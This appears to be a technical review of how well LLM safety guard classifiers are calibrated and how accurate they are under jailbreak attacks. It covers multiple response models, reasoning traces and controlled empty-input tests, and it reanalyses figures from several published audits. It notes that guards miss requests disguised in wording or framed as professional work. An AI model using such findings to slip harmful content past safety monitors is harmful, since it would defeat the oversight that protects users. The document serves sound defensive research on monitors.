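The audit's results allow fairer comparisons than the ones it reports. HarmBench's plain prompts are a better baseline for the jailbreaks because they too are all unsafe. In the companion set of replies, the guard receives the plain request instead of the jailbreak, so the prompt is nearly the only difference between the two sets.

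| Guard (ECE, %) | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Replies, with plain prompt | Replies, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
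| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| Mean | 37.2 | 50.8 | 19.8 | 20.3 |

On prompts, jailbreaks hurt calibration most in Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the three guards that did best on plain harmful requests. Their ECE rose by 29 to 37 points. Llama Guard was already so poorly calibrated that jailbreaks made almost no difference, and both Aegis-Guards were somewhat better calibrated on jailbreaks than on plain requests. The comparison is imperfect because the plain prompts come from a different part of HarmBench and the jailbreaks are based on different requests.

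When guards classified responses, jailbreaking the prompt made no difference on average to expected calibration error (ECE). ECE rose for four guards and fell for five, with changes of up to 12 points. This is decent evidence that a jailbroken prompt does not by itself ruin the calibration of response classification, at least for the attacks in this set.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether prompt length could explain the result, since many jailbreaks are long. They split the prompts into three length ranges and measured the Llama Guards' ECE on each. Llama Guard's ECE was 68.4% on the shortest prompts and 66.2% on the longest, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 49.6% to 33.4%. Calibration was therefore no worse on long prompts, and for Llama Guard 3 it was clearly better. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that something else about the jailbreaks causes the miscalibration.

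### Doubt rather than overconfidence

On the jailbreak prompts, WildGuard has an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues present this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable confidence. They are right, but WildGuard's confidence here is too low rather than too high.

To see this, let $TP$ be the share of all prompts that WildGuard correctly flagged and $E$ the share it got wrong. Then

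$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{2(1 - 0.928)}{0.928}\,TP \approx 0.155\,TP$$

Correct flags and errors cannot add up to more than all the prompts, so $TP \le 1 - E$. This gives $E \le 0.155/1.155$, or 13.4%. The error rate is exactly 13.4% if every prompt is unsafe and lower if some are safe.

The earlier bound, that overconfidence adds no more to ECE than the error rate, holds even if some of the prompts are safe. At most 13.4 of the 34.9 points can therefore come from overconfidence, and at least 21.5 must come from underconfidence, which means that the average confidence of the correct verdicts is 75% or less. This conclusion assumes that the published ECE and F1 are accurate and that "unsafe" is the positive class for F1.

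In their appendix discussion of the length experiment, Liu and colleagues similarly write that adversarial prompts produce varying levels of uncertainty instead of overconfident predictions.

For the other guards the paper prints no F1 values in figures, only a chart, but ECE alone sets a floor on some error rates. A right verdict has a confidence of at least 0.5, so it can add at most half a point per percentage point of prompts, and a wrong one can add at most a full point. Hence

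$$\text{ECE} \le 0.5(1 - E) + E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E \ge 2\,\text{ECE} - 1$$

Llama Guard, with an ECE of 69.3%, must have misclassified at least 39% of the prompts, and Llama Guard 2 at least 19%. Llama Guard 3's ECE of 46.2% doesn't imply any minimum error rate. A guard that flagged every jailbreak with confidence 0.54 would have about that ECE, and so would one that missed 46% of them and was fully confident in every verdict.

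These two guards are both badly calibrated under jailbreaks, but they would need different treatment. The first blocks every attack at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.6, so the operator should keep the threshold low. The second misses nearly half the attacks at any threshold, and human review of uncertain verdicts would not help because the guard gives no uncertain verdicts. An audit of attacks should therefore report the miss rate and the average score along with calibration.

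### A later audit with lower numbers

Lek and colleagues compared their own LLaDA-Guard with twelve existing guards on seven test sets: three of prompts, three of replies, and one (PHTest) of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito. None of the sets is a separate jailbreak test. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.8%. The lowest among the existing guards were Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%, WildGuard at 10.9% and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian at 11.8%.

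The smallest Granite Guardian model had the worst average ECE, at 25.8%. It flagged 72% of the harmless PHTest prompts and had an ECE of 65% on them. Without PHTest, its average would be about 19%.

These numbers are lower than those in the earlier audit, even for the same guard on the same benchmark. The difference is easiest to examine for Llama Guard 3, because its F1 and overall share of wrong verdicts can be calculated from the error rates that Liu and colleagues report.

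| Llama Guard 3 (%) | F1, Liu and colleagues | F1, Lek and colleagues | Wrong verdicts, Liu and colleagues | ECE, Liu and colleagues | ECE, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 54.2 | 54.0 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 78.9 | 79.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| XSTest | 88.4 | 88.4 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 68.7 | 67.8 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 26.6 |

The F1 values agree almost exactly, so the guard very probably gave the same verdicts in both studies. Yet on the three prompt sets, one study's ECE is nearly double the other's. The difference must come from the confidences or from how each study calculated ECE from them. Differences in the prompt template, the tokens counted and the bins could all contribute.

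In the earlier audit, ECE exceeds the share of wrong verdicts in all four rows, and in 19 of the 21 pairings of a Llama Guard with a prompt set. Overconfidence alone cannot produce that, so some verdicts must have been underconfident, which is hard to reconcile with the audit's description of the Llama Guards as overconfident. In the later audit, ECE is below the error rate in all four rows, as one would expect from a guard that is only overconfident.

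My best guess would be a difference in scoring code, but nothing published settles it.

This doubt also applies to the WildGuard calculation above. If the earlier audit's code understated confidence, WildGuard may have been more confident under jailbreaks than its published ECE implies. Rankings within one audit are safer to use than the absolute numbers.

Lek and colleagues also report scores that penalize confident errors more heavily than ECE does. Llama Guard 4 has an unremarkable average ECE of 12.7%, but its negative log-likelihood is 1.69, while no other guard exceeds 0.65. A guard that gave every item a score of 0.5 would get 0.69, so by this measure Llama Guard 4's probabilities were worse than no information, although most of its verdicts were right. Its Brier score of 0.127 suggests that roughly one verdict in eight was wrong. Errors that rare can produce such a high negative log-likelihood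 only if the guard, when wrong, typically gave the correct label a probability of a few in a million.

The same study counts "overconfident errors", which are wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard had few of them and Qwen3Guard had substantially more, even though the largest Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe items, with an average AUPRC of 94.1%. Lek and colleagues plot these rates without printing the values. They also divide by all examples rather than by all errors, so a guard's rate can improve because it makes fewer errors, even if its confidence in the remaining ones is just as high.

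### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark tests general-purpose language models and dedicated guards on the same items. It takes about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, and half of the items are harmful. This balance removes one source of confusion in the earlier audits, where the share of unsafe items varied between sets.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident when Hu read their confidence from token probabilities, with an ECE between 12.6% and 36.8%. Their stated confidence had a lower ECE for every model, between 4.0% and 18.9%, but token probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on all six. An operator would therefore prefer stated confidence for estimating the probability that a verdict is right, and token probabilities for choosing which verdicts to send to human review.

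OLMo-2-7B had the best-calibrated stated confidence but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its token-probability ECE of 12.7% was also among the lowest, but this figure combines 31.0% on harmful items with 6.3% on benign ones. Llama-3.1-8B instead flagged 85% of the benign items. Its ECE was 73.0% on those and only 3.0% on the harmful ones, so a test set containing only attacks would have hidden both its false positives and its poor calibration on benign items.

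Hu tested four guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out one about everyday moral judgements.

| Guard (%) | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 |

The guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, but WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage on the benchmarks that share their names because their training data overlaps with those benchmarks. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, which explains some of its misses. For all four guards, ECE was below the average error rate, as in the audit by Lek and colleagues.

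One of the seven benchmarks, WildGuard's own, includes jailbreak-style prompts. The general-purpose models had a mean ECE of 18.9% on it, compared with 20.7% across all seven, so they were no worse calibrated on this benchmark than on average. However, the set mixes attacks with ordinary prompts, and Hu does not separate the two.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar attacks

A guard may do well on a public benchmark because its developers trained it on the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new. Many of the new ones presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the most accurate guard overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. With 145 new prompts,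 the margin of error on the 33.8% figure is about 8 points.

The public and new prompts also differ in how many are harmful. Nearly all the new prompts (135 of 145) are harmful, while the public group contains about 500 harmless ones. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore score worse on the new prompts even if it detects harm equally well in both groups. Young's totals allow a separate comparison of the harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its gap remains when the harmless prompts are excluded. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its published gap of 26.2 points comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts.

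Young also based the new prompts on attacks that seemed likely to succeed, and notes that the data cannot show whether Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training. An unfamiliar style of attack would produce the same drop.

Young recorded labels and not confidence, so these results don't measure calibration, but low accuracy does limit how good it could be. A guard that picks the more probable of two labels has at least 50% confidence in its choice, so if its accuracy is 33.8%, its ECE is between 16.2% and 66.2%. Eight of the nine guards for which Young lists separate results were below 50% on the new prompts, so they must have been overconfident there if they chose labels this way. The arithmetic for WildGuard on Harmbench-adv implied underconfidence instead. WildGuard was right on 41.5% of Young's new prompts, compared with at least 86.6% of the jailbreaks in the older set, so the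 direction of its miscalibration seems to depend on the kind of attack.

Young also found that NVIDIA's Nemotron guard answered the user's request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its outputs, and that a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian did so in 11.1%. A confidence score could hide this failure, because the usual softmax over the two label tokens would still return a number however improbable both tokens were.

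### Guards released in 2025 and 2026

Little published work measures ECE under attack for the newest guards. In June 2026, Biswas still named the audit by Liu and colleagues, which tested only guards from 2024 or earlier, as the closest calibration study. Lek and colleagues cover Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, but only on general benchmarks. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of how rewording affects guards, reports an ECE of 28.3% for the smallest Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, which is also not a jailbreak test.

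The closest study is *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own guard with thirteen other methods, including Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Each method received the first 5 to 20 tokens of a language model's reply and estimated the probability that the finished reply would be unsafe. The language model completed each reply 16 times, and the correct score was the share of completions that a judge model classified as unsafe, so 4 unsafe completions gave a score of 0.25.

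In one setting, with replies from Qwen3-8B, ProbGuard had an ECE of 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best competing method, a version of Qwen3Guard built to read replies as they appear. These values are not comparable with those of the other audits because the target is a forecast about text that does not exist yet and the labels came from a trained judge model rather than a person. ProbGuard was also trained on exactly this target.

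Huang and colleagues used six jailbreak methods only in a separate experiment that measured how often attacks succeeded. ProbGuard kept the success rate at or below 1% after processing ten tokens. A guard with badly calibrated scores could achieve the same result if the attacks scored above its threshold.

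## Tests on responses written by different language models

The audits described so far mostly pooled replies from several response models. A guard may be well calibrated on one model's replies and badly on another's, and a pooled figure would not show the difference. This difference matters to any operator that replaces its response model but keeps its guard.

### Nine guards on ten response models

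Liu and colleagues split Harmbench-adv, their set of jailbreak prompts and replies, by the model that wrote the reply. They dropped models with few replies and kept ten, which wrote 540 of the 602 replies. The last column of the table below gives each guard's ECE on the whole set.

| Guard | Lowest ECE (%) | Highest ECE (%) | Average of the ten | Undivided set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5 (Llama2) | 49.4 (Solar) | 31.7 | 30.8 |
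| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8 (Qwen) | 39.4 (Zephyr) | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1 (Qwen) | 36.5 (Koala) | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.2 (Solar) | 40.8 (Llama2) | 31.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 17.4 (Qwen) | 36.3 (Starling) | 27.6 | 12.1 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 6.4 (Qwen) | 26.7 (Koala) | 20.1 | 27.1 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 3.0 (Qwen) | 30.1 (Solar) | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| MD-Judge | 14.4 (Qwen) | 26.2 (Koala) | 21.2 | 12.9 |
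| WildGuard | 9.2 (Qwen) | 37.3 (Koala) | 19.8 | 13.1 |

Some of this variation is due to chance, because each subset has only 33 to 69 replies. Such small samples also push every ECE upwards. If a guard were right 80% of the time whichever model wrote the reply, its measured accuracy would still vary between subsets of average size (54 replies) with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of ten such accuracies would average about three standard deviations, or 17 points.

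MD-Judge, Llama Guard 3, HarmBench (Llama) and both Aegis-Guards have ranges of only 12 to 20 points, so these could be mostly noise. The other four guards have ranges of 27 to 39 points, which chance alone would rarely produce.

### How often each response model complied

Llama Guard had its lowest ECE on Llama2's replies, but also its lowest F1, at 44.4%. This can happen when the response model rarely writes harmful replies, because a guard that misses most of them is still right nearly all the time.

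Liu and colleagues list the size of each subset but not how many of its replies were harmful. The subsets are small enough to work out some of these counts from F1. On Zephyr's 33 replies, WildGuard and both HarmBench classifiers had an F1 of 94.5%, and the only whole numbers that fit are 26 correct flags and 3 errors. Between 26 and 29 of the replies were therefore harmful.

For Llama Guard on Llama2, the smallest counts that fit are 2 correct flags and 5 errors. On Solar, the counts could be either 13 correct flags and 22 errors or 16 and 27. The table shows the smaller counts in each case, on the assumption that all the errors were misses. This is reasonable because Llama Guard rarely flags safe content.

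| Llama Guard | Llama2 | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 69 | 45 |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 35 |
| Harmful replies missed | 5 (71%) | 22 (63%) |
| Wrong verdicts | 7% | 49% |
| Published ECE | 10.5% | 49.4% |

On these counts, Llama Guard was slightly better at detecting harmful replies from Solar than from Llama2. Its ECE was nearly five times as high on Solar because Solar complied with far more of the requests. Other counts fit the Llama2 figure too (4 correct flags and 10 errors, for example), but they imply more wrong verdicts, which is less consistent with an ECE of 10.5%.

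The extremes for HarmBench (Mistral) have a different cause. Its F1 on Qwen's replies was 100%, so it made no errors and its ECE of 3.0% is slight underconfidence. On Solar, an F1 of 87.5% means that at most 22% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more than that to ECE, so at least 8 of the 30.1 points come from underconfidence. The same calculation finds some underconfidence in 27 of the 90 pairings of a guard with a response model. (The earlier doubts about this audit's scoring code apply here too.)

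A newer dataset confirms that response models differ in how often they write harmful replies to the same prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. The share of harmful replies ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

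An operator who switches between two such models changes the base rate of harmful replies fourfold, which is enough to disturb a guard's calibration even if the guard handles both models' writing equally well. A fair comparison of response models would need the same share of harmful replies from each, or a correction for the difference.

### The training-diversity explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalise poorly when their training replies come from a single model. NVIDIA trained the Aegis-Guards on replies from Mistral, and Meta trained Llama Guard on replies from internal Llama models. The two HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard learned from replies by a wider mix of models.

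The averages fit this explanation. The three guards with varied training replies averaged an ECE of 18.6% to 20.1% over the ten response models, compared with 27.6% to 31.7% for Llama Guard and the two Aegis-Guards. Several other results fit less well:

- Varied training should make a guard more consistent across response models. But the three guards with varied training have ranges of 20 to 28 points, and the Aegis-Guards have ranges of only 19.
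- A guard trained on one model's replies should do best on that model's relatives. Zephyr, OpenChat and Starling all derive from Mistral 7B, yet Aegis-Guard Permissive had a mean ECE of 32.5% on those three and 25.5% on the other seven. Aegis-Guard Defensive did slightly better on the relatives, at 29.9% against 32.1%.
- On the undivided set, the advantage nearly disappears. Aegis-Guard Permissive has the lowest ECE of all nine guards, and HarmBench (Llama) has the second highest.

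The last comparison also reveals an inconsistency in the audit. When a test set is split, the subsets' average ECE, weighted by size, cannot be lower than the ECE of the whole set, because overconfidence in one subset can offset underconfidence in another only when they are pooled. Yet for HarmBench (Llama), the weighted average over the ten subsets is 19.7%, while the ECE of the whole set is 27.1%. The 62 replies that Liu and colleagues left out of the subsets would need an ECE of at least 92% to explain the difference, and a classifier this accurate could hardly be wrong about nearly all of them. The two figures probably come from different runs or different prompts. The same guard's ECE of 15.1% on nearly the same replies with plain prompts would be much more consistent with the subset average.

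Two of the three guards with varied training were also connected to the test set. According to *HarmBench* (2024), its developers chose the set's responses partly by their own classifier's verdicts. They then trained the Llama classifier in 15 rounds, and its accuracy on this set rose steadily. The final version made 41 errors on 602 responses, agreeing with the human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for Llama Guard.

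Part of that gap comes from the labelling rule, which counts a reply as harmful only if it carries out the specific behaviour the prompt was meant to produce, so a reply that is harmful in some other way counts as a negative. The HarmBench classifiers learned this rule, while Llama Guard learned to flag anything that breaks Meta's policy.

WildGuard is therefore the only guard with varied training replies and no such connection. It also differs from the others in its base model and training prompts, so its results cannot isolate the effect of varied replies.

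The kind of models that wrote a guard's training responses may matter more than how many there were. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) points out that developers often collect these responses from safety-trained models, whose refusals are almost always labeled safe. A guard can then learn to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety. A test in HarmBench fits this account. An uncensored model opened its responses with a refusal but then carried out the request. Llama Guard classified 50.8% of these responses correctly, and the HarmBench classifier 95.7%.

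Training on replies from the models a guard will screen seems to help. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on replies from their seven models and tested it on the same models' replies to new prompts. Its AUPRC rose from 0.252 to 0.885. But the fine-tuning also taught the guard their definition of harm, and they held out no response model, so the result doesn't show how the guard would handle replies from an unfamiliar one. A cleaner test would be to train one base model on several mixes of replies, all labelled by the same rule, and compare the resulting guards on replies from a model that none of them had seen.

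### Four judges against human labels

Jailbreak researchers often use guard models as judges of whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of such judges against human labels on adversarial replies, with 6,642 labels. It covers four response models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B) and 100 HarmBench requests. The researchers sent the requests either unchanged or altered by one of four automated attacks, and sampled many responses to some prompts. The judges were Aegis-Guard, HarmBench (Llama), Llama Guard 3 and JailJudge, a classifier built to recognise jailbreaks.

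People rated each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. A reply could get a high rating even if its instructions would not work. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired workers to label the other 4,272. When they checked 90 of the hired workers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

The main comparison used a subset of 2,746 replies in which half the replies for each pairing of attack and response model were harmful. Guessing would therefore score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was only a little higher (the paper gives both 53% and 57%).

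Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench (Llama) was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge in general. However, the 20 pairings average only 137 replies each, so these percentages each have a margin of error of about 8 points, and the 45% does not clearly show performance below chance.

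A different threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's replies, JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges' scores for these replies also showed no consistent relation to the five-point human ratings, even after the researchers averaged several judges' scores.

None of these results measures calibration, but accuracy this low limits how well calibrated a confident guard can be. If a guard is right 55% of the time and has an average confidence above 0.9, its ECE must be above 35%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not report how confident its judges were.

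### Why the judges scored so low

The researchers first ran a separate classifier, StrongREJECT, over all the attack outputs and sent human labellers only the replies it classified as harmful. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling everything would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

Most of StrongREJECT's verdicts were wrong. According to the paper, people found 1,437 of the replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. It prints these shares as 78% and 22%, but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that the number of replies falls as the harm rating rises, which supports the counts over the percentages.

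The judges were therefore tested on replies that a similar classifier had already flagged, rightly or wrongly. A guard can score near chance on such replies and still be right about almost all the others. Suppose 500 of 10,000 replies are harmful. A screening classifier catches 450 of them and wrongly flags 475 harmless ones, so people label those 925 replies. A second guard flags 405 of the 450 harmful replies and also wrongly flags 380 of the 475 harmless ones. Its accuracy on the labelled replies is 500 / 925, or 54%. If it passes everything that the screener passed, it is right on 9,525 of the 10,000 replies, or 95%.

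Mishra and colleagues' data show the same effect on a smaller scale. Two people labelled 1,050 replies, 150 from each response model, including many that the judge (a Gemini model) had rated safe. The judge agreed with one person on 95.4% of the replies and with the other on 92.6%. Their totals also let us separate the replies the judge flagged from those it passed.

| Share of the judge's verdicts that each person shared | First person | Second person |
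|---|---|---|
| All 1,050 replies | 95.4% | 92.6% |
| 887 replies judged safe | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 163 replies judged harmful | 84.7% | 57.7% |

The second person rejected over two-fifths of the judge's harmful verdicts, although overall agreement was above 92%. The two people also disagreed with each other on 7.4% of the replies, so some of these cases have no clear right answer. (The sample was probably not a simple random one either, since the judge called 15.5% of it harmful, compared with 3.7% of the full dataset.)

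*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) cites *A Coin Flip for Safety* and reports much better agreement. Pal ran plain and jailbreak prompts on twelve response models, scored the replies with one classifier, and had one person re-check about 80 replies per model. Cohen's kappa between the classifier and the person (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.71 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.91 for the largest Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

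Agreement was lower for response models that complied with more jailbreaks (a correlation of −0.96). It was only weakly related to the classifier's average confidence (a correlation of 0.31, not distinguishable from zero with twelve models), so an operator who watched only that average would have had little warning about which models' replies the classifier judged badly. However, with 80 replies per model, each kappa is uncertain by 0.15 or more.

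Taken with these two studies, the near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is best read as a result about disputed replies. It provides little evidence about a guard's accuracy on all traffic, and it can't be used to measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed.

Disputed replies still matter because they decide the outcome of many jailbreak studies. Researchers usually count an attack as successful once a judge flags any of its outputs, so an attack that generates thousands of outputs will collect false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people found harmful. In one comparison, the attack that relied on mass sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. A flag from the same judge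 was therefore much weaker evidence of harm for that attack than for the others.

### When judges agree

If one guard's confidence is unreliable, an operator might run several guards and trust the verdicts on which they agree. This works only if the guards make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested the idea by computing a concordance score for each reply. If a share $p$ of the judges call the reply harmful, the score is

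$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19, and an even split 0. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

The researchers also measured a judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed the same, but it fell from 54% to 17% for one judge and from 59% to 30% for another. Filtering the replies through StrongREJECT probably strengthened this pattern, because it selected harmless replies that look harmful to classifiers of this kind.

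HarmBench's two classifiers also share errors on a set without that filter. The Llama version misjudged 41 replies and the Mistral version 51, with 26 replies misjudged by both. If their errors were independent, only three or four would have overlapped. The classifiers have different base models, but the Mistral version was trained on half of the Llama version's data.

As a partial remedy, the same researchers suggest that evaluators test attacks only on requests whose replies the judges classify well. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. They measured this accuracy on the same data they used to choose the requests, so it would probably be lower on new replies. Operators cannot use this remedy, because users choose the requests.

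### Reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a trace, before their final reply. A trace can contain harmful instructions even when the reply is a refusal, so an operator who shows or stores traces may want to screen them too. Traces are also a new kind of text for guards trained only on prompts and finished replies.

In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, traces and final replies. They used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, many altered by one of ten kinds of attack. Four models answered them: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. Discarding incomplete outputs left 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and reply.

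| Guard (F1, %) | Prompts | Traces | Final replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
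| Mean of all 18 guards | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts and worst on traces. But F1 depends on the share of unsafe items, which was 57% for prompts, 46% for traces and 45% for replies. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 73% on prompts, 63% on traces and 62% on replies. That ten-point difference between prompts and traces is as large as the difference between the guards' averages on them, so traces may be no harder to judge than prompts. Traces and replies have nearly the same share of unsafe items, so the guards' lower average on traces is a sign that traces are harder to judge than replies.

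Six guards did worse on traces than they would have by flagging everything. One was WildGuard, whose F1 was 27 points lower on traces than on prompts, the largest drop among the 18 guards. WildGuard was trained on responses from a varied mix of models, but this evidently did not prepare it for traces.

The best guards still made many errors. YuFeng-XGuard missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones. The attack that hurt guards most disguises the wording of the request. On prompts altered by this attack, F1 on traces was 38.9% for YuFeng-XGuard and 15.3% for PolyGuard. These low scores may partly reflect another change in the base rate, because a response model will seldom write anything harmful in answer to a disguised request it cannot read.

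Three language models chose the labels in *TRACE* by majority vote. People stepped in only when none of the models in the majority could support its verdict with an exact quotation from the text. If language models share errors as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, some labels will be wrong in the same direction as the guards' verdicts, and the guards will look more accurate than they are.

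General-purpose guards also performed poorly on traces in a smaller test with human labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, had people annotate 2,200 traces from eight reasoning models. Their own guard, trained on traces, reached an F1 of 91.8% and outperformed Llama Guard 4 by 35.6% and GPT-4o by 15.8%, but it had the advantage of training data built for the same benchmark.

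Neither study examines how confident the guards are in their verdicts, so it is unknown whether they are less confident about the unsafe traces they miss.

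## Controlled experiments on what changes a guard's score

A controlled experiment changes one feature of an input and keeps the correct label the same, so any change in the guard's score is due to that feature. Audits and human-labelled tests reveal failures but don't isolate the causes, because they compare guards on different texts.

### Empty prompts

Liu and colleagues tested guards on a prompt containing only a space, a prompt containing only the word "unsafe", and a space as both prompt and reply. The table covers the six guards that classify both prompts and replies.

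| Probability of "safe" (%) | Prompt is a space | Prompt is "unsafe" | Prompt and reply are spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 53.1 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 77.7 |

A prompt containing only a space is harmless, so WildGuard is correct to label it safe with 99.5% confidence, but Aegis-Guard Defensive wrongly labels it unsafe with 70.6% confidence.

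Three of the six guards labelled the word "unsafe" as unsafe, all with more than 80% confidence, and the other three still labelled it safe. The word's effect on the guards' scores varied less than their labels did. It multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 14 for Llama Guard and 17 for WildGuard. Of these two, only Llama Guard changed its label, because WildGuard's initial probability of "safe" was close to 1.

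The score for an empty input therefore works like a built-in base rate, 24.5% unsafe for Llama Guard and 0.5% for WildGuard. Two guards could respond equally strongly to weak signs of harm and still reach opposite verdicts, each with high confidence. One-word prompts are unusual, though, and the content of longer texts may outweigh this base rate.

### Replies judged by their prompts

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the three Llama Guards judge only the reply in response classification. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a space. An empty reply can't be harmful, so "safe" is always the right answer. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones. The two older versions showed the same pattern, so the prompt affects how all three guards classify the reply.

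A guard with no reply to read may judge the prompt instead. In a more realistic test, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The table shows how much each guard's results rose with the unsafe prompt.

| Guard | Rise in share of replies flagged (points) | Rise in average unsafe score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 | 38.6 |
| WildGuard | 30.8 | 29.2 |
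| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 | 20.6 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Lek and colleagues put the effect at about 30% for WildGuard and several others, but their own numbers are more spread out than that.

For the first five guards, the average score and the share of replies flagged rose by about the same number of points. This would happen if the affected replies went from being scored almost certainly safe to almost certainly unsafe while the other scores barely changed. In that case, the false alarms would be high-confidence errors, but other changes in the scores could produce the same averages.

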